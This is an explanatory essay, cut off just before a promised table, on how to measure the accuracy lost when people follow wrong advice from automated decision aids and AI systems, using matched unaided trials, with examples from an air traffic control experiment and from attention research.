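# How wrong automated advice changes human accuracy, measured against matched trials without the aid

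## Why errors made with a failing aid need a baseline

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer to a person who makes the final decision. Examples include spelling checkers and programs that suggest diagnoses to doctors or advise air traffic controllers on keeping aircraft apart. When an aid is wrong, some of the people using it make errors, but people also make errors without any help, so the aid may not have caused all of them. To estimate how many errors the aid added, researchers give the same people equivalent problems without the aid, at the same points in the session, and compare the error rates.

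The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It reports evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

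In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave people five choices between two SUVs for a delivery business that wanted the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. For the last choice, the experimenters picked a pair that included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The AI tool tends to report that car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which makes the roomier vehicle look smaller. Users of the AI tool relied too much on wrong information of this kind, but a person reading specifications on a website could confuse the same two figures. Both groups faced the same last pair, so the ordinary-search group shows roughly how often people choose the wrong car without the tool.

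### Terms

For example, an airport security officer might inspect X-ray images of luggage using software that marks the bags it classifies as dangerous. Each bag is one trial, the usual term for a single decision in an experiment. The software's reliability is the share of trials on which it is right. An automation failure is a trial on which it gives a wrong recommendation or fails to signal something it should.

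The officer can make two kinds of error with a failing aid. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as pulling aside a harmless bag because the software marked it. An omission error is missing an event that the aid failed to signal, such as letting through a bag with a knife in it because the software left it unmarked. Bengio and colleagues note that research in aviation and task monitoring has found both kinds of error with automated systems that involved no AI.

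Agreement means giving the same final answer as the aid, for whatever reason. Reliance is the influence of the aid's output on how a person reaches an answer. An officer who spots a knife and only then notices the software's mark agrees with the software without relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise notes that in experiments where people answer before and after seeing the advice, nobody can infer reliance from the final answer if the first already matched the advice.

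Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. When the navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefits.

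Experimenters often need narrower definitions of misuse and disuse, so that they can count cases trial by trial. *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, an experiment by Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues on judging whether simulated aircraft will come too close, defines misuse as acting on wrong advice and disuse as disregarding right advice. Neither definition implies that the person was foolish, since someone who sensibly follows a very reliable aid will occasionally act on wrong advice.

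Disuse, or rejecting correct advice, can be more common than following wrong advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice on 75% of trials. People overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. They followed wrong advice on 15.3% of all trials (own calculation from the published averages). These percentages measure how people responded to the advice, not what they would have answered without it.

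### Thirty errors in a hundred failures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the officer inspects 1,000 bags and the software labels each one "search" or "clear". The software is 90% reliable, so it mislabels 100 bags. The officer makes 30 errors on those 100 bags.

If officers without the software would get 5 of the same 100 bags wrong, the images are easy and the bad recommendations added about 25 of the 30 errors. If unaided officers would get 28 wrong, because the images are murky and a folded knife looks much like a phone charger, the aid added about 2 errors, and removing its recommendations would hardly help on these bags. A supervisor who had only the results of the aided session could not tell which was the case.

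Subtracting the totals does not identify which 25 errors the aid caused. If wrong recommendations made the officer look harder at a few bags and get them right, those successes would offset some of the harm in the total.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), the raw error rate overstates the damage from false advice. The study had 917 people answer questions about YouTube videos. One group had only the videos, a second also had a helpful AI assistant, and a third had an assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible but false answers in the last. In that last round, this group's accuracy was around 20% on questions where people had not watched the part of the video that contained the answer.

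The error rate of about 80% overstates how many people the false answers misled, because people without the assistant also did badly when they skipped the relevant part. For the longer videos, they were right about half the time (49.6%, own calculation from the published averages), so the false answers account for roughly 30 of the 80 points. Møller and colleagues put the drop in accuracy at 29 to 32 points for people who had skipped the relevant part and 5 to 9 points for those who had watched it. These subgroup results call for some caution because participants chose what to watch, and people who skip a video with a chatbot at hand may differ from people who skip it without one.

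Many experiments do not make this comparison. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Only about five of them compared accuracy with the AI's advice to accuracy without it. Ten of the studies use a scoring rule that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had first given the same wrong answer on their own. Under that rule, the airport officer over-relied 30 times, whether unaided officers would have made 5 errors or 28.

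Twenty of them did use a procedure in which people answer first, then see the advice, then may revise. The first answer is a kind of baseline, and a precise one, because it comes from the same person judging the same item. But this procedure requires people to answer before the advice appears, and many aids do not work that way. The airport software shows its recommendation beside the image from the start, so the officer never gives an unaided first answer. The baseline then has to come from separate trials or separate people. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses separate people for some of its data, inferring how often people accepted advice by comparing their decisions with those of a group that saw the same cases without AI advice.

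### Why trials with correct advice are not a baseline

An experimenter with no unaided trials can compare accuracy when the aid fails with accuracy when it is right, but the difference may not be due to bad advice alone. Suppose the airport officer is right on 97% of the 900 bags for which the software gives correct advice, and on 70% of the 100 for which it fails. The gap of 27 percentage points may include both an increase in accuracy from good advice and a decrease from bad advice.

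To separate the two effects the experiment needs a manual condition, in which people do the task without the aid. A matched manual trial is a trial in that condition whose stimulus (here, the X-ray image) and position in the session correspond to those of a particular aided trial. With matched manual trials, Strickland and colleagues calculate two differences:

Failure cost = accuracy on matched manual trials − accuracy on automation failure trials

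Correct-advice benefit = accuracy on trials with correct advice − accuracy on their matched manual trials

Both formulas put the expected direction first, so a positive failure cost means that people did worse with wrong advice than with none, and a positive benefit means that they did better with right advice than with none. Either can come out negative. Applied to the invented example, with bags of equal difficulty throughout, they give:

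| | Unaided officers err on 5 bags in 100 | Unaided officers err on 28 bags in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 97% | 97% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy on matched manual trials | 95% | 72% |
| Failure cost | 25 points | 2 points |
| Correct-advice benefit | 2 points | 25 points |
| Gap between correct and wrong advice | 27 points | 27 points |

The two columns have the same aided results and the same gap, but the gap is almost entirely harm from bad advice in the left column and almost entirely help from good advice in the right.

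Difficulty can also differ between the two sets of bags, and then the gap has a third ingredient. An aid may fail on exactly the images that people find hard. Suppose unaided officers are right on 95% of the bags that the software classifies correctly and on 72% of the bags that it gets wrong. The gap of 27 points now consists of a correct-advice benefit of 2, a failure cost of 2, and 23 points that were there before anyone switched the software on. In general:

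Gap = correct-advice benefit + failure cost + difference in unaided accuracy between the two sets of items

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) contains the figures needed to break such a gap into its parts. Participants answered test questions on subjects from general knowledge to spotting deception, either unaided or after seeing the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, each with a short explanation. The comparison covers 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, of which it had answered 46 correctly and 76 wrongly.

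With assistance, people were right on 60.9% of the questions that the model had answered correctly and 24.6% of the others, a gap of 36.3 points. Unaided people were right on 43.5% and 19.3%, a gap of 24.2 points, so two thirds of the difference was there without the assistance. The rest arose because assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong. The two gaps, the two-thirds share and the 5.3-point increase are our own calculations from the published averages.

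People did slightly better with assistance even on questions where the model was wrong, although a difference of that size could easily be chance. Seeing two answers may have helped, since the second could be right when the model's main answer was not. Xu and colleagues interpret the lack of improvement on these questions as a sign of overreliance, but their averages give no indication that assistance lowered accuracy there. Someone who looked only at the 24.6% would probably have guessed that it did.

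A manual condition is not enough if the experimenter compares only overall accuracy, because the total mixes gains and losses. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes research that compares the overall performance of people using an AI system with that of people working alone. In the left column of the table, the officer with the software is right on 943 of 1,000 bags and the officer without it on 950. Overall accuracy differs by less than one percentage point, although the officer with the software is 25 points less accurate on a tenth of the bags.

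### Tasks with two possible answers

The airport task allows two answers, search or clear, and so does the choice between two SUVs. This has a consequence that is easy to overlook when reading published results. On a failure trial the aid recommends the wrong answer of the two. A person who agrees with it is wrong, and a person who disagrees is right, because only one other answer exists. Therefore:

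Accuracy on failure trials = 1 − rate of agreement with wrong advice

If the officer is right on 70% of failure trials, the officer agreed with the software on the other 30%, so reporting both figures gives the same information twice. Eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use an agreement fraction, the share of decisions on which people agree with the AI. Raees and Papangelis also relay the objection that, when reliance is scored by final answers, a person whose answer matches the AI's advice may have thought the same thing anyway.

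In the manual condition, people work without the aid and give the same wrong answer for 5% of the easy bags and 28% of the murky ones. With the wrong advice, both rates are 30%, so the advice raises the error rate by 25 percentage points for the easy bags and 2 points for the murky ones. The difference is the same whether it is calculated from accuracy or from agreement with the aid.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can reject wrong advice and still be wrong, so accuracy no longer equals the rate of rejecting wrong advice. Many of the questions that Xu and colleagues used had several options or asked for a written answer. On questions where the model was wrong, participants who rejected its suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. Experiments with tasks like these therefore have to record both accuracy and agreement with the advice.

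## How a failure trial is matched to a manual trial

The airport example assumed that there were unaided trials equivalent to the ones on which the software failed. Strickland and colleagues built such trials into their air traffic control experiment. They analysed results from 24 people, who each made 2,400 decisions, half with a decision aid and half without.

### Judging whether two aircraft will conflict

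Each trial showed a simulated radar display with two aircraft flying straight towards the point where their paths crossed. Participants had to decide whether the pair would conflict, which meant coming within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other at the same time. All the aircraft flew at 37,000 feet, so only the horizontal distance mattered. A label beside each aircraft gave its speed, and a line ahead of it showed where it would be in one minute.

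Participants had eight seconds to press one key for "conflict" or another for "non-conflict", and could not steer the aircraft. The aircraft were two to three and a half minutes from their closest point to each other, so participants had to judge by eye how the flights would continue.

The paths always crossed at right angles, which means that two speeds and two distances settle the answer. If the aircraft are d₁ and d₂ nautical miles from the crossing point and fly at speeds v₁ and v₂, then (own derivation from the published set-up):

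Closest distance = |d₁v₂ − d₂v₁| / √(v₁² + v₂²)

For example, one aircraft is 24 nautical miles from the crossing point and flies at 480 knots (nautical miles per hour), and the other is 31 nautical miles away and flies at 600 knots. The first reaches the crossing point after three minutes and the other six seconds later. They come within about 0.6 nautical miles of each other, which is a conflict. If the distances were 16 and 34 nautical miles instead, the aircraft would arrive 84 seconds apart and miss each other by about 8.7 nautical miles.

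Strickland and colleagues left out borderline cases. The pairs of aircraft in conflict came within 1.5 nautical miles of each other, and the other pairs stayed at least 8.5 nautical miles apart. People still made mistakes because they had only eight seconds to compare two speeds and two distances.

In the aided blocks, "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" appeared under each aircraft's label. This advice was right on 90% of trials. Strickland and colleagues set the task's difficulty so that people would also be right about 90% of the time on their own. Correct advice could therefore raise accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, while wrong advice could lower it by much more.

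The participants were psychology students and members of a community research pool. Shayne Loft, a co-author, had earlier used the same task with other colleagues to test expert controllers. Strickland and colleagues tested 27 people and excluded three because one received the conditions in the wrong order, one did no better than chance without the aid, and a computer error spoiled the third person's data.

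Each participant came for two sessions of about 90 minutes, at most ten days apart. After 40 practice trials without the aid, they completed a 600-trial block with advice and a 600-trial manual block in each session. Strickland and colleagues counterbalanced the order of the blocks across the two days.

### Making a counterpart for each failure

The aid gave wrong advice on one randomly chosen trial in every ten aided trials. Each participant encountered 120 of these failures over the two sessions, 60 on pairs in conflict and 60 on pairs not in conflict. Every failure had a matching trial in a manual block.

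Suppose the aid fails on trial 247 of the aided block by labelling the pair from the example above "NON-CONF". The aircraft are 24 and 31 nautical miles from the crossing point. On trial 247 of the manual block, the same participant sees two aircraft with the same speeds and distances from the crossing point, but this pair approaches from another direction and has different callsigns. A row of hash signs replaces the advice.

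Matching on speeds and distances controls for item difficulty. The failures were chosen at random, so they were already unlikely to fall on much harder pairs than the other trials, but with 60 failures of each type some imbalance could remain by chance. Matching removes that imbalance, at least for the features that determine the answer. Unaided accuracy was 89% both on the manual trials matched to failures and on the other manual trials, so the aid had not failed on unusually hard pairs.

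Matching trials by their trial number controls for practice and fatigue. People improved at the task, from 84% accuracy in the first session to 88% in the second, and they may also tire over 600 trials. If the failures came late in a block and the manual trials early, either change could look like an effect of wrong advice.

Matching trials by their number within a block is not quite enough, because one block comes before the other. When the manual block is second, its trial 247 is the 847th main trial of the day. Varying the order of the blocks spreads any advantage or disadvantage of coming second over both conditions.

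Matching also creates a problem, because someone who sees the same pair of aircraft twice may remember the answer, especially after getting it wrong the first time. Strickland and colleagues therefore changed the callsigns and rotated the whole picture by a random angle, keeping the two paths at right angles. Rotation makes a pair harder to recognise without changing the closest distance, which depends only on the aircraft's speeds and their distances from the crossing point. Some people may find aircraft coming from the left easier to judge than aircraft coming from below, but with random angles such differences should average out over many trials.

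For the same reason, they shuffled the order of the pairs between blocks, but the failure trials kept their trial numbers. A pair shown with correct advice could appear anywhere in the manual block, and the baseline for correct advice is all the manual trials that are not counterparts of failures. As a result, the loss of accuracy from wrong advice is measured against more closely matched trials than the gain from correct advice is.

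The manual display has a row of hash signs under the labels so that people see a similar amount of text in both blocks. Without the hash signs, the extra text in the aided block could account for some of the errors there. "CONFLICT", "NON-CONF" and the row of hash signs all have eight characters, so they take up about the same space.

This makes the two displays alike, but people may still look at them differently. Participants were told to ignore the hash signs, which never change, but they have a reason to read the advice, which changes from trial to trial and is usually right. Any time they spend reading the advice remains part of the difference between the conditions.

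### What still differs between the blocks

By trial 247 of the aided block, the participant has seen 246 recommendations, 24 of them wrong, and has been told that the automation is highly reliable but not perfect. Some participants may look at the aircraft less carefully because the recommendation is probably right, while others may look more carefully because of the warning. Either habit would affect accuracy on the failure trial apart from any effect of the wrong advice itself, and the manual block has no equivalent.

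Trials matched by their number in the sequence can also differ in how long the participant had been working, because each trial ended as soon as the participant answered. In the first session, people took longer to answer in the aided block, so they had been working longer when they reached a given trial.

Participants got more information from feedback in the aided block. In both blocks, a wrong answer brought up a message with the correct one, and the participant had to click a button to continue. After a correct answer, the next trial began. In the aided block, participants could also use this feedback to tell whether the advice had been correct. The aid had failed if they agreed with it and saw an error message, or rejected its advice and saw none. At the end of each aided block, participants also learned how often they had wrongly agreed and wrongly disagreed with the aid, whereas after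 a manual block they learned only their accuracy.

The largest difference in the written rules concerned money. Participants could earn up to 5 Australian dollars per block on top of their basic payment or course credit:

Manual block: pay = $5/600 × (right answers − wrong answers − missed trials)

Aided block: pay = $5/600 × (right answers − 9 × wrong answers that agreed with the aid − wrong answers that disagreed with it − missed trials)

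Accepting wrong advice therefore cost nine times as much as rejecting correct advice. The table shows what three participants would earn in a block of 600 trials if each gave 540 right answers and missed none (my calculation from the published formulas).

| | Wrong answers agreeing with the aid | Wrong answers disagreeing with the aid | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aided block, follows all advice | 60 | 0 | $0.00 |
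| Aided block, ignores all advice | 6 | 54 | $3.60 |
| Manual block | no advice | no advice | $4.00 |

All three are right on 90% of trials, but the participant who follows all the advice earns nothing. Under these rules, accepting a recommendation pays only if it has more than a five-in-six chance of being right. In the manual block, it pays to choose whichever answer seems more likely, even if only slightly (own calculation).

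Participants did not know the exact weights, but they knew that accepting wrong advice would reduce their bonus substantially more than rejecting correct advice. Strickland and colleagues chose this scheme to keep people from relying mainly on the aid, and they note that people might use advice differently if the penalty for accepting wrong advice were small. Because of this penalty, wrong advice probably reduced accuracy less than it would have with equal penalties. The experiment did not test this, because no participant worked with the aid under equal penalties.

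The failure cost measures how wrong advice from a particular aid changes people's accuracy under particular instructions and payoffs. It does not isolate the effect of reading the wrong word, because the same word could reduce accuracy less if it came from a less reliable aid. *Automated decision aids* (2023), a follow-up that used the same kind of task, found that an aid with 75% reliability affected people's choices less than one with 95% reliability.

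Whether this is a weakness depends on the purpose of the comparison. An airport considering luggage software needs to know whether its officers would do better with it than they do now. The software would change the officers' expectations and habits as well as their display, so the airport has good reason to count those changes as effects of the software. A psychologist studying how one misleading word affects one decision would need a narrower comparison.

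### Neutral baselines in research on attention

Psychologists who study attention have long argued about a similar baseline. In a typical experiment, a cue points to a place on a screen shortly before a target appears, and a person responds to the target as quickly as possible. The cue is valid if the target appears in that place and invalid if it appears somewhere else.

People respond faster after valid cues than after invalid ones, but we can't tell from this difference alone whether valid cues help or invalid cues hurt. *Visual attention*, a review of the field, explains that Michael Posner and colleagues solved this by adding neutral trials, which give no information about where the target will be. The benefit of a valid cue is how much faster people respond than on neutral trials, and the harm of an invalid cue is how much slower they respond. In research on decision aids, manual trials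 serve as the neutral trials, correct advice corresponds to a valid cue, and wrong advice corresponds to an invalid one.

Adding such a baseline can reverse the interpretation of a familiar result. In one version of the task, the screen shows two rectangles, and one end of a rectangle lights up as the cue. When the target appears somewhere else, people find it faster at the other end of the same rectangle than at an equally distant place on the other rectangle. This suggested that paying attention to an object might help people see all of it.

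Yeshurun and Rashal (2017), in *The Typical Advantage of Object-Based Attention Reflects Reduced Spatial Cost*, added neutral trials on which all four ends of the two rectangles lit up. People were faster on these than when the target appeared at the uncued end of the cued rectangle. Having the target on the cued object therefore only reduced the cost of a misleading cue. Two experiments, each with 21 people, gave this result.

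Yeshurun and Rashal lit up all four ends, instead of leaving the cue out, so that every trial gave the same warning that a target was about to appear. The aircraft experiment used hash signs for a similar reason, to remove the information and change as little else in the display as possible. But a display without information may still affect people in other ways.

John Jonides and Robert Mack discussed what should count as a neutral trial in their 1984 paper *On the Cost and Benefit of Cost and Benefit*, which researchers still cite on this question. Kerzel, Balbiani and colleagues (2022) describe problems with two common choices in *Statistical learning in visual search reflects distractor rarity, not only attentional suppression*. People may be less alert on neutral trials that have no cue, while identical cues at every possible place can make the target easier to detect than a single cue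 would.

Low alertness makes people slow on neutral trials, so valid cues appear more helpful than they are and invalid cues less harmful. Cues that make detection too easy on neutral trials inflate the apparent cost of invalid cues and hide some of the benefit of valid ones. Hahner and Nieder (2023), in *Costs and benefits of voluntary attention in crows*, make a related objection to animal experiments without neutral cues. A cue also tells the animal that a target is coming, so part of its advantage over no cue may have nothing to do with location.

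*Mexican Hat Modulation of Visual Acuity Following an Exogenous Cue* reports an experiment with no neutral condition, because the researchers were concerned that a supposedly neutral cue might interact with the target and add an unknown influence. Leaving it out avoids a misleading baseline, but the experiment then can't separate how much a cue helps performance from how much it harms it.

Reading research gives reason to be especially careful with meaningless strings. Readers pick up some information about the next word before they look directly at it. To measure how much this helps, experimenters often replace the next word with unrelated letters until the reader's eyes reach it, then compare reading times with those when the word is visible from the start.

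Hutzler, Schuster and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of parafoveal masks with the incremental boundary paradigm*, found that such strings slow readers down, which accounts for part of the apparent benefit of seeing the next word. They estimated the benefit at 45 milliseconds using a method that made the next word harder to see instead of replacing its letters. They speculated that the usual comparison would have given between 55 and 85 milliseconds.

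The hash signs in the aircraft experiment are probably less disruptive, because they do not cover anything that people need to see. If they did distract participants, they would lower accuracy in the manual block and make the failure cost look too small. In the invented airport example, suppose officers without the software are really right on 95% of bags, but something distracting on the manual display lowers that to 93%. The failure cost would then appear to be 23 percentage points instead of 25, and the correct-advice benefit would appear to be 4 points instead of 2. The sum stays at 27 points, because an error in the baseline lowers one figure by as much as it raises the other.

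In cueing experiments, different cues can have similar total effects but divide them differently between cost and benefit. *Effects of Spatial Cuing on Luminance Detectability* (Luck, Hillyard and colleagues, 1994) describes an earlier experiment by Hawkins and colleagues in which people tried to detect faint spots of light. When the cue was an arrow in the middle of the screen, valid cues helped and invalid cues hurt. When the cue was a brightened box at one of the possible locations, the combined effect was about the same, but only the cost was statistically significant.

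The balance between the harm from wrong cues and the gain from correct ones also varied between Luck and colleagues' own experiments. They measured how well people could tell whether a spot was present, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one condition of their first experiment, wrong cues lowered the score by 0.044 and correct cues raised it by 0.019. In a similar condition of their second, the two effects were nearly equal, at 0.105 and 0.108 (own calculations from the published averages). The combined effect was also larger in the second experiment, and Luck and colleagues could not tell which of several changes in procedure was responsible.

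A failure cost therefore depends partly on how the experimenter sets up the manual condition. With hash signs under the aircraft labels, the comparison leaves out most of the effect of extra text on the screen. A blank space would also have been a reasonable choice, and the comparison would then include that effect, which might suit an employer comparing a new display with an old one.

### Mixing unaided trials into aided blocks

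Many attention experiments mix neutral trials with valid and invalid ones instead of running them in separate blocks. In their second experiment, Luck and colleagues presented 336 neutral trials in unpredictable order among 1,344 valid and 336 invalid ones. Hahner and Nieder gave two carrion crows neutral cues on 20% of trials, mixed with the others. An experiment on a decision aid could do the same by withholding the advice on randomly chosen trials in an aided block.

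Mixing unaided trials with aided ones holds constant much of what differs between separate blocks. Participants bring the same recent experience of the aid and the same habits to an unaided trial as to the trials around it. If the penalties for errors are also the same, the difference in accuracy between unaided trials and failure trials is closer to the effect of the wrong advice itself.

An experiment with both kinds of unaided trial could split the failure cost into two parts:

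Failure cost with separate blocks = (accuracy in the manual block − accuracy on unaided trials in the aided block) + (accuracy on unaided trials in the aided block − accuracy on failure trials)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that airport officers are right on 95% of bags in a manual block. In a block where most bags come with advice, they are right on 92% of bags without advice, 97% with correct advice, and 70% with wrong advice. Measured against the manual block, the failure cost is 25 percentage points, of which 3 come from working in a block where advice is usually available and 22 from receiving wrong advice instead of none. If the unaided bags in the mixed block were the only baseline, the failure cost would leave out those 3 points, and the benefit of correct advice would appear to be 5 points instead of 2.

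The weakness of mixed trials is that the surrounding trials can change how people perform on them. In *Revealing List-Level Control in the Stroop Task*, Bugg, McDaniel and colleagues (2011) studied people naming the colour in which a word appears, which is harder when the word names another colour, such as "red" in green letters. When the share of such mismatches in a list changed, so did performance on neutral trials, where word and colour don't conflict.

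People also often do worse on a task when it is mixed with another than when they do it alone, even when the task is the same as on the previous trial. Rubin and Meiran, in *On the Origins of the Task Mixing Cost*, had people sort items by colour or by shape and found this cost only with items that people could sort either way. Participants answer the same question about an aircraft pair with or without advice, so mixing aided and manual trials may do less harm. But participants who are used to seeing advice might wait for it or read something into its absence, as they might with an aid that sometimes gives no advice.

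Separate blocks are better for estimating how accurate people would be without the aid. Unaided trials inside an aided block are better for comparing wrong advice with missing advice once people are using the aid. Strickland and colleagues used only separate blocks, so their data cannot be used to separate the accuracy lost on failure trials into the two parts in the formula.

### The same people or separate groups

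Each participant in the aircraft experiment worked both with and without the aid, so differences in ability between groups cannot explain the drop in accuracy when the aid was wrong. The design also lets researchers measure how much accuracy each participant gains from correct advice and loses from wrong advice, and then examine whether the people who gain most also lose most. They could not do this if each person worked in only one condition.

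The drawback is that one block can affect the next. Counterbalancing the order solves this if the effect is the same whichever condition comes first. For example, suppose practice adds 2 percentage points to the second block, and each condition comes second half the time. Both conditions then gain 1 point on average, and the difference between them stays the same.

Effects that run in only one direction do not cancel out. Suppose 600 trials with an aid leave people out of practice at judging aircraft themselves, so their accuracy falls by 4 points in a later manual block. If a manual block has no similar effect on a later aided block, average manual accuracy and the failure cost will both be 2 points too low. Researchers can check for this by comparing manual blocks that came first with those that came second.

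Using separate groups avoids this problem and removes the need to disguise repeated items, since nobody sees an item twice. In the SUV study, both groups could see the same final pair of cars, whereas Strickland and colleagues had to rotate and rename their aircraft pairs.

Using separate groups usually requires more people, because the groups may differ by chance. Kerzel and colleagues used separate groups in an experiment where people searched for a shape while ignoring an item in a distracting colour. In one group, the distracting item usually appeared in the same place. It slowed people by 50 milliseconds there and by 139 milliseconds in the places where it was rare. Other researchers had mostly attributed this kind of difference to people learning to suppress the usual place.

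The item slowed people by 99 milliseconds in the baseline group, where it appeared equally often in all places. About half of the difference therefore came from extra distraction in the rare places. Kerzel and colleagues tested 40 people in the baseline group and 39 in the other. They had calculated that four people would be enough to detect the difference between frequent and rare places within one group, but the differences they needed to detect between groups were much smaller.

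The two groups were about equally fast on trials without the distracting item, with average response times of 834 and 837 milliseconds, so a general difference in speed was unlikely to explain the results. An experiment with separate aided and manual groups could make a similar comparison by giving everyone the same unaided trials before introducing the aid.

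## How much accuracy and time wrong advice costs

In the air traffic control experiment, participants were right on 73% of the trials on which the aid gave wrong advice and on 89% of the matched manual trials. The failure cost was therefore 16 percentage points. Correct advice raised accuracy from 89% to 94%, a benefit of 5 points. Strickland and colleagues also measured how long participants took over the trials they got right:

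| | With the aid | Matched manual trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, wrong advice | 73% | 89% | −16 points |
| Accuracy, correct advice | 94% | 89% | +5 points |
| Time per correct answer, wrong advice | 2.48 s | 2.02 s | +0.46 s |
| Time per correct answer, correct advice | 2.08 s | 2.03 s | +0.05 s |

Participants made about 27 errors per 100 aid failures, but they would have made some of those errors without the aid. Attributing all of them to the aid would overstate the harm by more than two thirds (own calculation from the published averages).

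Participants were still more accurate overall with the aid, because it was right nine times in ten. Their accuracy across the whole aided condition was about 92%, compared with 89% on their own and 90% for the aid alone. If wrong advice lowered accuracy by 16 points and right advice raised it by 5 whatever the aid's reliability, an aid would have to be right more than about 76% of the time to improve accuracy overall (own calculations from the published averages).

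The effects of correct and wrong advice probably vary with the aid's reliability. *Automated decision aids*, the follow-up with reliabilities of 75% and 95%, found the same pattern as the first experiment. Compared with the manual condition, people were more accurate with correct advice and made more errors with wrong advice, and they were slower when they got a trial right despite wrong advice. The 75% aid affected both choices and response times less than the 95% aid did, and people trusted it less. A break-even point calculated from one aid is therefore a poor guide to another.

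Wrong advice lowered accuracy about three times as much as correct advice raised it. But correct advice changed a larger share of the answers it could affect. It corrected about 5 of the 11 errors that participants made per 100 unaided trials, while wrong advice spoiled about 16 of the 89 answers that would have been right.

### The time it takes to overrule the aid

Participants who were right on a failure trial had rejected the advice, so overruling the aid took an extra 0.46 seconds, an increase of 23%. This figure excludes trials on which participants accepted the wrong advice.

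Measuring the delay only on correct answers could make it look too small. People may have followed wrong advice mostly on pairs that were hard to judge, which take longer anyway. The remaining correct answers would then come from easier pairs than the correct answers in the manual trials. Either way, participants were both slower and less accurate with wrong advice, so they were not simply giving up speed for accuracy.

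Correct advice did not save time to offset this delay, but the delay shrank with practice. With correct and wrong advice weighted equally, participants were on average 0.39 seconds slower with the aid than without it in the first session and 0.13 seconds slower in the second. The second difference was not statistically significant.

A half-second delay hardly matters when two aircraft are at least two minutes from their closest point. But Strickland and colleagues warn that an imperfect aid could slow people down enough to matter in work under heavy time pressure.

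### Testing the difference

Strickland and colleagues used a statistical model to analyse whether each trial's response was right or wrong. Its factors included the condition (aided or manual) and whether the advice was correct. Manual trials had no advice, so each took the label of its matched aided trial, which was "automation incorrect" if the advice was wrong and "automation correct" otherwise.

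The test that matters is the interaction between the two factors. It compares the gap between the two kinds of trial with the aid to the same gap without it:

Interaction = (94 − 73) − (89 − 89) = 21 percentage points

The second bracket removes any difference in difficulty between the two sets of pairs, which here was zero. (The model works on a transformed scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, but the logic is the same.)

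The interaction was significant at p < .005, but it does not alone establish that wrong advice did any harm, because the 21 points are the sum of the accuracy gained with correct advice and the accuracy lost with wrong advice. Strickland and colleagues separated the two by also comparing each kind of aided trial with its matched manual trials.

The overall effect of condition would be even more misleading here. Counting correct and wrong advice equally gives an average accuracy of 83.5% with the aid and 89% without it, which makes the aid look harmful, but correct advice was nine times as common as wrong advice in the experiment (own calculation from the published averages).

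### Why the same people gain and lose

Strickland and colleagues also calculated how much each participant gained from correct advice and lost from wrong advice. People who gained more tended to lose more, with a correlation of 0.79. This estimate is uncertain because there were only 24 participants, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.57 to 0.91 (own calculation). People who gained more also tended to take longer to overrule wrong advice, but that correlation, 0.42, was not statistically significant.

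Trust is the obvious explanation, since someone who trusts the aid will follow it whether it is right or wrong. But participants' answers to six questions about their trust in the aid, asked after the experiment, had no significant relationship with the benefit of the aid, the accuracy lost when it was wrong, or the delay. This is only weak evidence against trust as the explanation, because with 24 people a correlation had to exceed about 0.55 to count as significant (own calculation). *Automated decision aids* did find a link between trust and a cognitive model's estimate of how directly the advice drove people's decisions.

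Differences in skill could produce the same correlation even if everyone trusted the aid equally. Suppose one participant is right on 98% of pairs without help and another on 80%. Correct advice can raise the first participant's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points and the second's by up to 20. The first probably also has a clearer idea of where the aircraft are going and is less likely to abandon it when the advice is wrong. Differences in attention could have the same effect, because a bored participant who barely looks at the aircraft has little to go on except the advice.

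Chance variation in the manual scores is unlikely to explain the correlation. If someone happened to do badly in the manual blocks, their benefit from the aid would look too large and their loss when it failed would look too small, which would push the correlation down.

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked a larger sample of 160 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, first alone and then with answers from a simulated facial recognition system that was right 95% of the time. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%. Before using the system, participants rated their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. The difference between these ratings correlated at 0.32 with how much of the possible improvement they achieved.

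Trust therefore mattered, but it left most of the variation unexplained, and some of that must be chance. Even the 30 people who said they did not trust the system improved, by a median of 6.25 points, compared with 10 for the others. We cannot tell from this experiment who lost most from wrong advice, because each person saw only two wrong answers and so could only score 0%, 50% or 100% on those trials.

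### How many failures an experiment needs

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For one person's failure cost, if trials are independent of each other, it is:

Standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ is accuracy on matched manual trials, p₂ is accuracy on failure trials, and n is the number of failures. With accuracies of 0.89 and 0.73 and 120 failures, the standard error is 5 percentage points. A participant whose true drop in accuracy is 16 points would usually have a measured drop between about 6 and 26 points.

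With fewer failures, the measurement soon becomes useless for individuals (own calculations from the published averages):

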